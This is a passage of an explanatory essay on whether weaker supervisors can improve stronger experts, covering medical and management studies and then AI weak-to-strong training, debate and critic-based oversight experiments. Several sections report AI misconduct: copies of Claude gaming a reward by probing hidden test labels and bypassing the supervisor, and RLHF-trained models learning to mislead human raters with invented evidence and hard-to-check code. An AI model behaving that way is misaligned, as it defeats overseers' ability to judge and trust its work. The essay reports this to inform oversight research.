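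| Result | Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | No significant change in deaths | Infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days |

Nobody has tested these differences separately across the three programmes. Still, the Michigan organisers measured the infections they wanted to prevent, while Ontario required hospitals to publish a measure they could satisfy without changing their practices.

### Consultants in Indian textile mills

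Management consultants often advise people who have been in their trade for decades. In a randomised experiment published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert and three co-authors tested whether this helps at 17 firms that wove cotton fabric near Mumbai. An international consulting firm spent a month diagnosing problems at both the treatment and control plants, then four more months helping managers make changes at the 14 treatment plants.

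The consultants focused on 38 practices, most of them routine in American, European and Japanese factories. Managers were to record every defect and discuss the causes daily, maintain the looms on a schedule and keep track of the yarn in the storeroom. Many owners had seen no need for these practices. Some thought quality control unnecessary because their cloth was as good as that of other local firms.

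Plants in the treatment group adopted a further 38% of the practices, compared with 12% in the control group. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and defects fell by more than 40%. The owners had not sold the firms or handed them to better managers, so the gains came mostly from correcting the people already running them. The difference between the two groups suggests that a diagnosis achieves much less alone than when months of help follow it.

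The consultants knew more than the owners about running a factory systematically. They had studied at leading Indian business and engineering schools, most had worked with multinational companies, and they chose the 38 practices from their experience in industry. They did not need to know more about cotton, looms or local customers, because the new records showed a mill's staff which loom was producing faulty cloth, and the staff could repair it. The missing expertise therefore came from standard practice elsewhere and from the mills' own data. The consultants also spent months on persuasion and practical help.

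Bloom and three co-authors returned to the plants about nine years after the experiment began and published the results in 2020. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still clearly better managed than the control plants. Firms had also copied many practices to their other plants, though few had spread to other firms in the study. When plants dropped practices, managers most often blamed the departure of a key manager or directors who lacked the time to keep the practices going.

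### Whether a coach has to be better

A workplace coach often asks questions that help people set goals and examine how they work, instead of offering a solution as a consultant would. In 2023, Erik de Haan and Viktor Nilsson combined 37 randomised trials of such coaching and found an average benefit of 0.59 standard deviations, which would put the typical coached person ahead of about 72% of those without a coach. But in many of the trials people rated their own progress, and someone who has spent hours with a sympathetic coach may give a generous rating.

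Evidence from schools is more objective. In 2018 Matthew Kraft, David Blazar and Dylan Hogan reviewed 60 studies of coaching for teachers, most of them randomised trials. Coaching improved the quality of teaching by 0.49 standard deviations and students' test scores by 0.18. The benefits were smaller in programmes with more than 100 teachers. These coaches usually had teaching expertise themselves, so the studies provide little evidence about less expert coaches.

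One experiment comes closer to testing whether a helper who passes on techniques needs to be skilled. Jason Sandvik and three co-authors (2020) randomly paired salespeople at an American call centre and asked some pairs to discuss their problems using a worksheet. Their revenue per person rose by 24% on average, and much of the gain lasted for months. People gained more from a partner who sold more than most. John Papay and his co-authors paired struggling teachers in Tennessee with colleagues who were strong in the skills they struggled with, and the struggling teachers' students learned more.

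A coach who watches or asks questions may not need to be able to do the task. The coaching author John Whitmore told a story about ski instructors who stood in for tennis coaches without knowing how to play tennis. They used the same method of directing the player's attention, and experienced observers could barely tell their coaching from that of the tennis coaches. This is an anecdote, and it doesn't include a measure of how much the players improved.

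In 2011 the surgeon Atul Gawande, who co-wrote the WHO checklist study, described asking a retired surgeon to watch him operate. The retired surgeon noticed that the light had drifted away from the wound and that Gawande sometimes raised his elbow too high. A layperson could have noticed the light, but probably not the elbow. Non-expert coaches draw on what the person they coach already knows, and add an outside view and set time aside for thinking. No trial has compared expert and non-expert coaches who used the same method with highly skilled professionals.

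### A formula made from the expert's own judgements

An outsider can improve on an expert's predictions using only the expert's earlier predictions. Suppose a doctor predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital after an operation, using one score for the patient's frailty and another for the operation's complexity.

| Frailty | Complexity | Doctor's prediction | Formula | Actual stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
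| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

A statistician who knows no medicine can work out the doctor's usual rule. The doctor predicted an average of 8 days for the two frail patients and 4 for the others, so each point of frailty added 2 days. The same comparison for complexity gives 7 and 5, or 1 day per point. The formula that fits these averages is

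predicted stay = 2 × frailty + complexity.

The doctor's predictions are off by 1.5 days on average and the formula's by 0.5, even though the statistician built the formula without using the actual stays. The formula applies the doctor's own rule every time, while the doctor sometimes departs from it, perhaps because they are tired or remember a recent patient.

The departures might also reflect knowledge. This doctor predicts an especially long stay when both scores are high, and may have learned that the two risks make each other worse. In general, let *m* be the correlation between the formula's predictions and the outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Let *R* be the correlation between the formula and the expert's judgements, and *d* the correlation between the expert's departures from the formula and the outcome. The expert's own accuracy is then

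*R* × *m* + √(1 − *R*²) × *d*.

If *R* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.5, this is 0.4 + 0.6*d*. The expert beats the formula only if *d* is above about 0.17, so the expert's departures from the formula have to contain a fair amount of insight.

Lewis Goldberg tested this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who had judged from a personality test whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, using the patients' 11 scores on the test. In 1979 Robyn Dawes compared these formulas with several others:

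| Method | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Average clinician | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to a clinician's judgements | 0.31 |
| Formula with random weights, but the right signs | 0.30 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.34 |
| Formula fitted to actual diagnoses and tested on other patients | 0.46 |

The formulas were only slightly more accurate than the clinicians who had produced them. Formulas with random weights did almost as well, as long as each score counted in the right direction. Most of the benefit therefore came from consistency and from knowing which scores to use, rather than from capturing how the clinicians weighed them. Fitting a formula to actual diagnoses helped much more, because it could capture patterns that the clinicians did not know.

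Later research broadly agrees. In a 2001 review, Scott Armstrong found that formulas fitted to experts' judgements were more accurate than the experts in eight of 11 comparisons, equally accurate in two and slightly less accurate in one. In 2020 Martin Yu and Nathan Kuncel reported that most formulas with random weights predicted job performance better than the experts who had assessed the candidates. Researchers have since suggested that removing inconsistency may also help explain why some AI models outperform the weaker models used to train them.

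A clinic that relies on the formula alone has replaced the clinician, even though the formula came from the clinician's own decisions. The formula corrects the clinician if the clinician sees its prediction and makes a better judgement as a result. People are often reluctant to use a formula's predictions. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched a formula make mistakes tended to abandon it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In later experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect formula if they could adjust its forecasts slightly, and their forecasts improved. Most participants were not experts in what they were predicting, so a specialist with years of experience may be harder to persuade.

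## Experiments that train strong AI models on weaker models' labels

A formula fitted to an expert's judgements can beat the expert by being more consistent. In December 2023, researchers at OpenAI reported that a large AI model can similarly outperform a smaller model whose labels it learned from. Using a small model in place of the non-experts in Cotra's proposal makes the experiment quicker and lets researchers repeat it on any task with known answers.

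### The founding experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. The models had gone through only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. For each task, the researchers did the following:

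1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor, and many of its labels are wrong.
2. They trained a large model, the strong model, on those labels alone.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the strong model can do.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

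(strong model's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the strong model 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

The strong models beat their supervisors in almost every trial, but by very different amounts:

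| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense | Over 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often over 0.5 for the largest strong models | Rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own answers |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 0.4 for some pairs closer in size | Training a series of models, each on labels from the one before |
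| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never over 0.2 | Extra training on the replies, without the ratings |

The reward for confidence made the biggest difference. Ordinary training always pushes the strong model towards the supervisor's label. Burns and colleagues added a term that also reinforced the strong model's own answer, even when it contradicted the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The term had little effect or made results worse when the two models were close in size.

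The poor result on chatbot replies is the most worrying, because developers use predictions of this kind to train chatbots on human ratings. Burns and colleagues concluded that such training will probably work badly for models far more capable than their raters unless researchers find better methods.

They also gave two reasons the experiment may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. First, a model that has read a great deal of human writing may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the supervisor's mistakes, whereas these strong models had no special practice at imitating small models. Second, the pretraining text probably contained examples of people doing similar tasks, which may have made the ability easy to bring out, but no such text will show anyone doing what only a superhuman model can do.

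An experiment with images addressed the second concern. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an older program that puts 56.6% of test images in the right category. The strong model had learned from images without category labels. After training on AlexNet's labels, it got 64.2% right, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. A model can therefore surpass its supervisor at a task that was absent from its pretraining.

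### Random mistakes and mistakes the model can copy

How much a strong model gains depends on the kind of mistakes its supervisor makes. Suppose 100 customer reviews complain about late deliveries, and the supervisor wrongly labels 20 of them positive. If those 20 are a random selection, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest, the strong model can learn only that such a review has an 80% chance of being labeled negative. It then answers "negative" every time and gets all 100 right, 20 more than its supervisor.

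Now suppose the 20 mislabelled reviews are sarcastic and all contain the word "great", as in "Great, another week without my parcel." The supervisor mistakes this for praise. The strong model can match every label by learning that complaints are negative unless they contain "great". It then makes the same 20 mistakes as its supervisor and gets 80 right. If the ceiling is 100%, the PGR is 1 with random mistakes and 0 with the sarcastic reviews.

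Burns and colleagues tested two extreme kinds of label error on science questions. When they flipped correct labels at random, the strong model became much more accurate than its labels. When the labels came from a supervisor whose reasoning the strong model could reproduce exactly, the strong model improved little on them, even though they were as accurate as the labels in the first test.

Another test made the supervisor's opinion trivial to copy by adding it to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the reward for confidence, the average fell from about 0.8 to about 0.05. A superhuman model that could easily predict its human supervisor's opinion might have the same problem, even if the opinion weren't included in the question.

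The mistakes of real weak models fall between these extremes. In the main experiments, larger strong models copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones did, but still copied some. The strong model's accuracy often rose early in training, then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but the researchers could find that moment only by checking against correct answers.

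### How theory explains the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain assumptions, the strong model improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it:

strong model's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them.

Each quantity is an average squared difference between two sets of numerical predictions. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the disagreement is 4, the strong model's error is at most 1.

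The proof treats every possible set of predictions as a point and uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The strong model can reach only some of these points, because its predictions have to build on what it learned in pretraining. In a simple case, the points it can reach form a straight line and the truth lies on that line. If the supervisor's predictions lie 1 unit along the line from the truth and 2 units off to the side, the supervisor's squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. Training brings the strong model to the point on the line closest to the supervisor. That point is 1 unit from the truth, so the strong model's squared error is 1. The sideways part of the error disappears because the strong model can't reproduce it.

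A supervisor 2 units along the line and 1 unit off it also has an error of 5, but it leaves the strong model with an error of 4. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a less accurate supervisor can be the better choice if the strong model cannot learn its mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, supervisors with an average error of 5 leave the strong model with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on which kind of mistake dominates.

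Charikar and colleagues assume that the strong model can represent the truth, and that if it can produce two sets of predictions, it can also produce their average. The second assumption holds if training adjusts only the model's last layer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) removes the second assumption but adds an error term that must be small for the strong model to outperform the weak one.

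Developers can't use this result to measure improvement just by counting how often the two models disagree, since the strong model might disagree because it has learned the wrong thing. Li and Cai construct two situations in which all the labels and predictions are identical and only the correct answers differ. In one, training on a particular supervisor's labels reduces the error by 3, and in the other it increases the error by 1. A developer can't tell which situation they are in from any amount of unlabelled data, but can from a limited number of correct labels, so someone must still be able to judge some of the answers.

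Pretraining determines which mistakes a strong model can avoid. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model that has to find one direction among a great many. From a random starting point, the model learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. Pretraining brings it close enough to the right direction that training on weak labels can move it closer.

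The next experiment used real language models, saved at hundreds of stages of pretraining. These were versions of Pythia and OLMo with about 7 billion weights each, and their supervisors had about 1 billion. At the earliest stages, the larger models did no better than their supervisors at judging which replies were more helpful or harmless. They began to do better as pretraining went on, and then the improvement levelled off.

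The theory also predicts a limit to what training on weak labels can achieve. In the simplified model, the guaranteed bound on the squared distance from the truth settles at

7*δG*/*μ* + 2*φ*²/*μ*².

The first term comes from noise in individual training steps, and developers can shrink it by reducing the step size *δ*. The second depends on *φ*, the supervisor's bias, and *μ*, how strongly the task pulls the model towards the truth. If *μ* is 1, a bias of 0.1 contributes 0.02 and a bias of 0.2 contributes 0.08. Longer training does not reduce this term. In Yao and colleagues' simulations, a well-pretrained model quickly beat its supervisor and levelled off, but with much more training its performance fell back towards the supervisor's level.

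Adding more labels can do similar damage. Random mistakes average out over many labels, but a trained supervisor makes systematic mistakes, which a student can learn to copy given enough examples. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for simple models that a student no more capable than its supervisor can still outperform that supervisor, provided it gets enough labels to learn from but not so many that it learns the supervisor's errors. They cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, which found that adding labels eventually erased the gain in language models too.

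The supervisor may also know things that the strong model does not. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a model that is 60% accurate can reach 75% by learning from one that is 70% accurate. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the questions, so the strong model could improve if it can combine its knowledge with the supervisor's. The paper compares 12 pairs of models. According to Li and Cai's summary, the gain depended on both the supervisor's accuracy and how well the two models complemented each other.

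### Getting good answers without any supervisor

A strong model that already has the ability it needs might do as well without a supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* by having pretrained models label their own training examples.

Their method searches for labels that fit together. Suppose the model has to mark four sums true or false: 7 + 5 = 12, 7 + 5 = 13, 9 + 4 = 13 and 9 + 4 = 14. Two different answers to the same sum can't both be true. If the model marks 12 and 13 as the respective answers, the labels follow a rule it has learned, correct arithmetic, and it can confidently predict each label from the other three. If it marks 7 + 5 = 12 and 9 + 4 = 14 as true, the labels follow no familiar rule and are harder to predict. The score for a set of labels is

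*α* × *P* − *I*,

where *P* measures how well the model predicts each label from the rest, *I* counts the contradictions, and *α* sets the balance between them. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it has settled on.

Models trained this way did about as well as models trained on correct answers:

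| Task | Trained on the model's own labels | Trained on outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct answers) |

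People got only about 60% right on the blog posts, so their labels would have been a poor guide for the model.

Wen and colleagues also trained two assistants from Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They trained one with a reward model built from labels that the pretrained model had generated, and the other with a reward model built from Anthropic's human labels. The two assistants scored about equally on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model scored the assistants, so the comparison does not directly show which one people would prefer.

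The method works only if the task matches a concept that is already natural to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by pretending to prefer poems that mention the sun and asking the model which of two poems was better. The model did no better than chance, because nothing in the poems could reveal an arbitrary preference. Principals still have to tell the model what they want, and Wen and colleagues say people must also check that the model has understood.

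Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests overstate how well such methods work. They built harder datasets in which some other feature stood out more than truth, true and false examples were unequal in number, or some questions had no definite answer. None of the methods they tried performed reliably on any of these challenges. These included training a model on correct answers to easy questions in the hope that it would then answer hard ones. Combining methods helped only partly.

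*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests a theoretical reason why success depends so much on the model. It shows that searching for coherent answers favours answers to which the pretrained model assigns high probability. This works if those probabilities are close to reality, but otherwise the search can produce a coherent set of wrong answers. People still contribute a great deal to the result, because they wrote most of the text from which the model learned those probabilities.

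These results make PGR harder to interpret, because it measures progress from the supervisor's score rather than from what the strong model could do without a supervisor. If the strong model that scored 72% in the earlier example could reach 71% by labelling its own examples, the supervisor's labels would have added only 1 point, yet the PGR would still be 0.6. Researchers need to run the same experiment without a weak supervisor to find out what the supervisor contributes.

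### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that AI systems had found much better methods of weak-to-strong training than its own researchers had. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong model was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had gotten their worst results.

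Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days. The copies shared their findings and code, worked for a total of 800 hours, and cost about $18,000.

Several of their methods estimate which of the supervisor's labels are reliable. One uses the supervisor's confidence and the strong model's own predictions to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. It then corrects the labels, trains the strong model on them, and uses the trained model to correct them again. This method reached 0.78. A simpler method, which trains first on the half of the labels in which the supervisor is most confident and then on all of them, reached 0.68.

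One method, which reached 0.93, relies very little on the supervisor at first. It searches inside the strong model for a pattern that separates the better reply from the worse one, using only the fact that reversing the order of the replies should reverse the answer. The pattern does not show which side is better, so the method chooses the side that agrees with most of the supervisor's labels. A supervisor only slightly better than chance could be enough to make that choice correctly. Later steps rely more on the labels, giving extra weight to examples on which the supervisor and the pattern agree.

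The human researchers improved the work without proposing any of the winning methods. When they gave each copy of Claude a different but vague starting direction, such as using tools that look inside models, the copies explored more widely. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these directions, the copies soon converged on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human score. Their work got worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. Similarly, Aghion and Tirole's busy principal can get more out of an agent by interfering less.

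But every attempt was scored against correct answers. Although the copies of Claude could not see the labels for the test questions, they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR, which can't be calculated without those labels. Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success. People supervising a model on questions they can't answer would not have such a score.

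Choosing the best of many attempts can also make a method look better than it is. If 100 methods all have a true PGR of 0.5, and chance moves each measured score up or down by about 0.1, the highest score would typically be about 0.75. Some copies of Claude exploited chance directly by training the same model from many random starting points, keeping the best one and using it to train the next.

The copies also found other ways to hack the reward. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the supervisor. In coding, the copies ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some discovered correct test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries,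 so they do not account for the 0.97.

To see whether the methods worked on other tasks, the researchers applied two of the best to mathematics and coding, allowing only the settings to change. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human score. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the results worse in coding. It relied on the strong model's own opinions, which were less accurate in coding. Luck on the original chat questions cannot explain the best method's success on both new tasks.

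When researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The detailed account by Wen and colleagues identifies this as the method that had reached 0.78, not the best one, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* and Anthropic's announcement both describe it as the best. The method's corrections depend on the strong model's own preferences between replies, and the simple test the researchers used to measure these preferences gave too weak a signal. The best method may do better on a production model, but Anthropic has not reported testing it on one.

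### Correction, elicitation or selection

The strong model might have been better than the supervisor from the start, so a PGR above 0 does not by itself show that the supervisor improved it. The best evidence for correction comes from the image experiment. The strong model could already distinguish images because of its pretraining, but it had no information about what people call the categories. AlexNet, the less capable supervisor, provided that information through its labels, and the strong model then classified images more accurately than AlexNet.

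For language models, elicitation explains more of the results. Their pretraining covers most of the concepts in these tests, and several of them did as well with their own labels as with correct ones. Elicitation is still a form of correction, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) shows that it might require little of the supervisor. In the paper's mathematical model, pretraining has narrowed a task to a small set of possible patterns, and the weak supervisor's labels identify the right one. The number of examples needed depends on the size of that set, not on the complexity of the full input. The labels can also improve the strong model's performance on this task without making it forget what it knows about others.

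The case for selection rests on how researchers found the methods. In Anthropic's experiment, correct answers were used to select which of many attempts to keep. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct answers many times, though they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end. Their supervisors had also been trained on correct answers. None of this explains why a strong model trained only on weak labels outperforms its supervisor, since ordinary training produced that result before anyone chose a better method. But the highest scores came from methods chosen by someone who had the correct answers.

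A supervisor without correct answers could still use a method that others had tested on questions with known answers, trusting that the method also works on questions nobody can check. The successful transfer from chat to mathematics and coding gives some reason for that trust, but those tasks also have known answers, and the only trial on a production model found no measurable gain.

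## Experiments in which weaker judges evaluate stronger AI systems

In weak-to-strong training, the weaker model labels examples without seeing the stronger model's work. In another group of experiments, a less capable judge, either a person or a smaller AI model, reads the stronger system's answers, and often its arguments, before deciding which answers are right. Most of these experiments only measure how often the judge decides correctly. They don't change the stronger system, so even a perfect judge would only select good answers. An experiment tests whether the judge can correct the system if developers train the system on the judge's verdicts, or if the system revises its work in response to the judge's comments.

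To score the judge, researchers need questions that are hard for the judge but whose answers the researchers already know. One way is to ask the judge about a long story that the stronger system has read and the judge has not. Another is to show the system and the judge the same mathematics problem or computer program and choose a judge with less skill.

The judge usually chooses between two answers. In some debates, people rather than AI systems argue the two sides. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser's answer is wrong half the time. Some studies also have the judge answer without help.

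### Debates about a hidden text

In the first experiments, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about stories they had little chance to read.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* with longer debates between skilled debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science fiction story and the judge had not. In each turn they could write up to 750 characters, including 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. Judges gave a probability for each answer and lost points for every extra round, so they had reason to continue only if they expected to learn something.

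The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, although the debates were about a third shorter. In nearly half of the debates that misled the judge, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy.

Stronger models soon changed that. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo to write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. This is how often the judges were right:

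| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. A consultant can defend a wrong answer unopposed, while a debater faces an opponent who can quote the passage that refutes it. Developers could therefore improve debaters by rewarding them for winning, without knowing the right answers. Arnesen, Rein and Michael did this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) by training models to debate against themselves. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports a similar gain from evolving the debaters' instructions over many rounds, but describes it as relatively weak evidence that the best debating strategy is to tell the truth.

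In all these experiments, the judge lacked facts that the debaters could supply by quoting the story. A patient helps a doctor in much the same way by mentioning an allergy the doctor didn't know about. The results do not show that debate can help a judge who has all the facts but cannot follow the reasoning.

### When the judge has the facts but lacks the skill

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate did better than consultancy on all of them, but consultancy is a weak baseline because half the consultants argue for a wrong answer. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

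The researchers also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. The judge was equally likely to believe the consultant whether the chosen answer was right or wrong. In a debate where one side could choose its answer, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices than it was with the consultant, and slightly worse at accepting right ones. This would matter in training, because a judge who approves wrong answers rewards the system for giving them.

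People do not always benefit from hearing both sides. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people answered questions on subjects they were unlikely to know much about. In one study they saw opposing arguments, and in the other a model guided their research. Neither method was better overall than simply consulting the model, which was already highly accurate and left little room for improvement.

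A larger human study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), found a benefit. It collected 507 judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about a more specific claim, such as that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for these aircraft.

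Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy group it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Debate therefore seems to help people abandon false beliefs, although random guessing would have given 50% accuracy. The five human experiments averaged about 100 judgements each, so the 9-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be chance. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

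In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. Unlike the human judges, both models could answer most of the questions correctly before the debate.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had one model solve a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a copy of that model criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge it. The judge could see the whole problem. They tested five pairs of models and scored the judge on how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions:

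| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | None measurable |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | None measurable |

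In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, if the critic claimed a program failed on a certain input, the judge could work through that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

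The judge may also do better if the two stronger models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered the accuracy of two stronger groups of judges by about 3%. Weak judges may find it easier to check an agreement than to decide between two sophisticated arguments, while stronger judges can learn from the debate.

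### Critics that point out errors

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first comment provided nearly all the benefit of debate, and further rounds made no measurable difference to the judge. A simpler approach is therefore to have an AI system review the work and show the judge what it finds.

To help people check code, OpenAI trained models to write comments on problems in other models' programs (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). For naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critics caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless.

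The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer that did not exist. The contractors could evidently check some of the critic's claims even when they would not have found the bug themselves.

A critic may improve the answers of a system stronger than itself. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a 14-billion-weight model answer questions, a 3.8-billion-weight model comment on each answer, and the larger model revise it. On a test of following detailed instructions, the larger model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On difficult science questions it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. With another pair of models, revision raised the number of correct answers to 60 competition mathematics problems from 43 to 45,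 although the critic could solve only 24 of the problems.

The weaker model may have corrected the stronger one, which gave better answers after receiving its comments. But Jin and colleagues compared the revised answers with first attempts, not with answers that the stronger model had revised without comments. Some models improve when merely asked to look again, as the experiments on reconsidering answers showed, so the comments may not have caused the improvement.

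The content of the critic's comments made some difference. In a further test on the science questions, the researchers gave the model 16 attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model scored 87.4% when they used one randomly chosen comment for all 16 attempts, and 83.3% when they chose comments that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. Without comments, it scored 83.8%.

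Jin and colleagues then trained the larger model to answer as it would after a useful comment. They used known answers to select only the comments that led to a correct revision, so the training doesn't show that a weak critic could improve the model on questions nobody else can check.

### Training a model to please its raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that a weak judge can corrupt a stronger system. The researchers trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback or a close imitation of it. People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

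Some evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a story was correct. They could read the story, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. Other evaluators, who were engineering or computer science students, had ten minutes to check a program. They could run the program and write tests for it, and they earned more for correct decisions.

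For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one built from people's judgements of similar answers and the other from chatbot users' ratings. They had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model. Instead, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had typically relied on two or three simple tests.

| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in people's approval | Wrong answers people accepted |
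|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | From 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Story questions | Chatbot users' ratings | 9.4 points | From 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simplest tests | 14.3 points | Up 18.3 points |

The models' answers were barely more accurate than before. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, but they had learned to defend wrong answers by inventing evidence or quoting the story selectively. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, but still failed on harder inputs.

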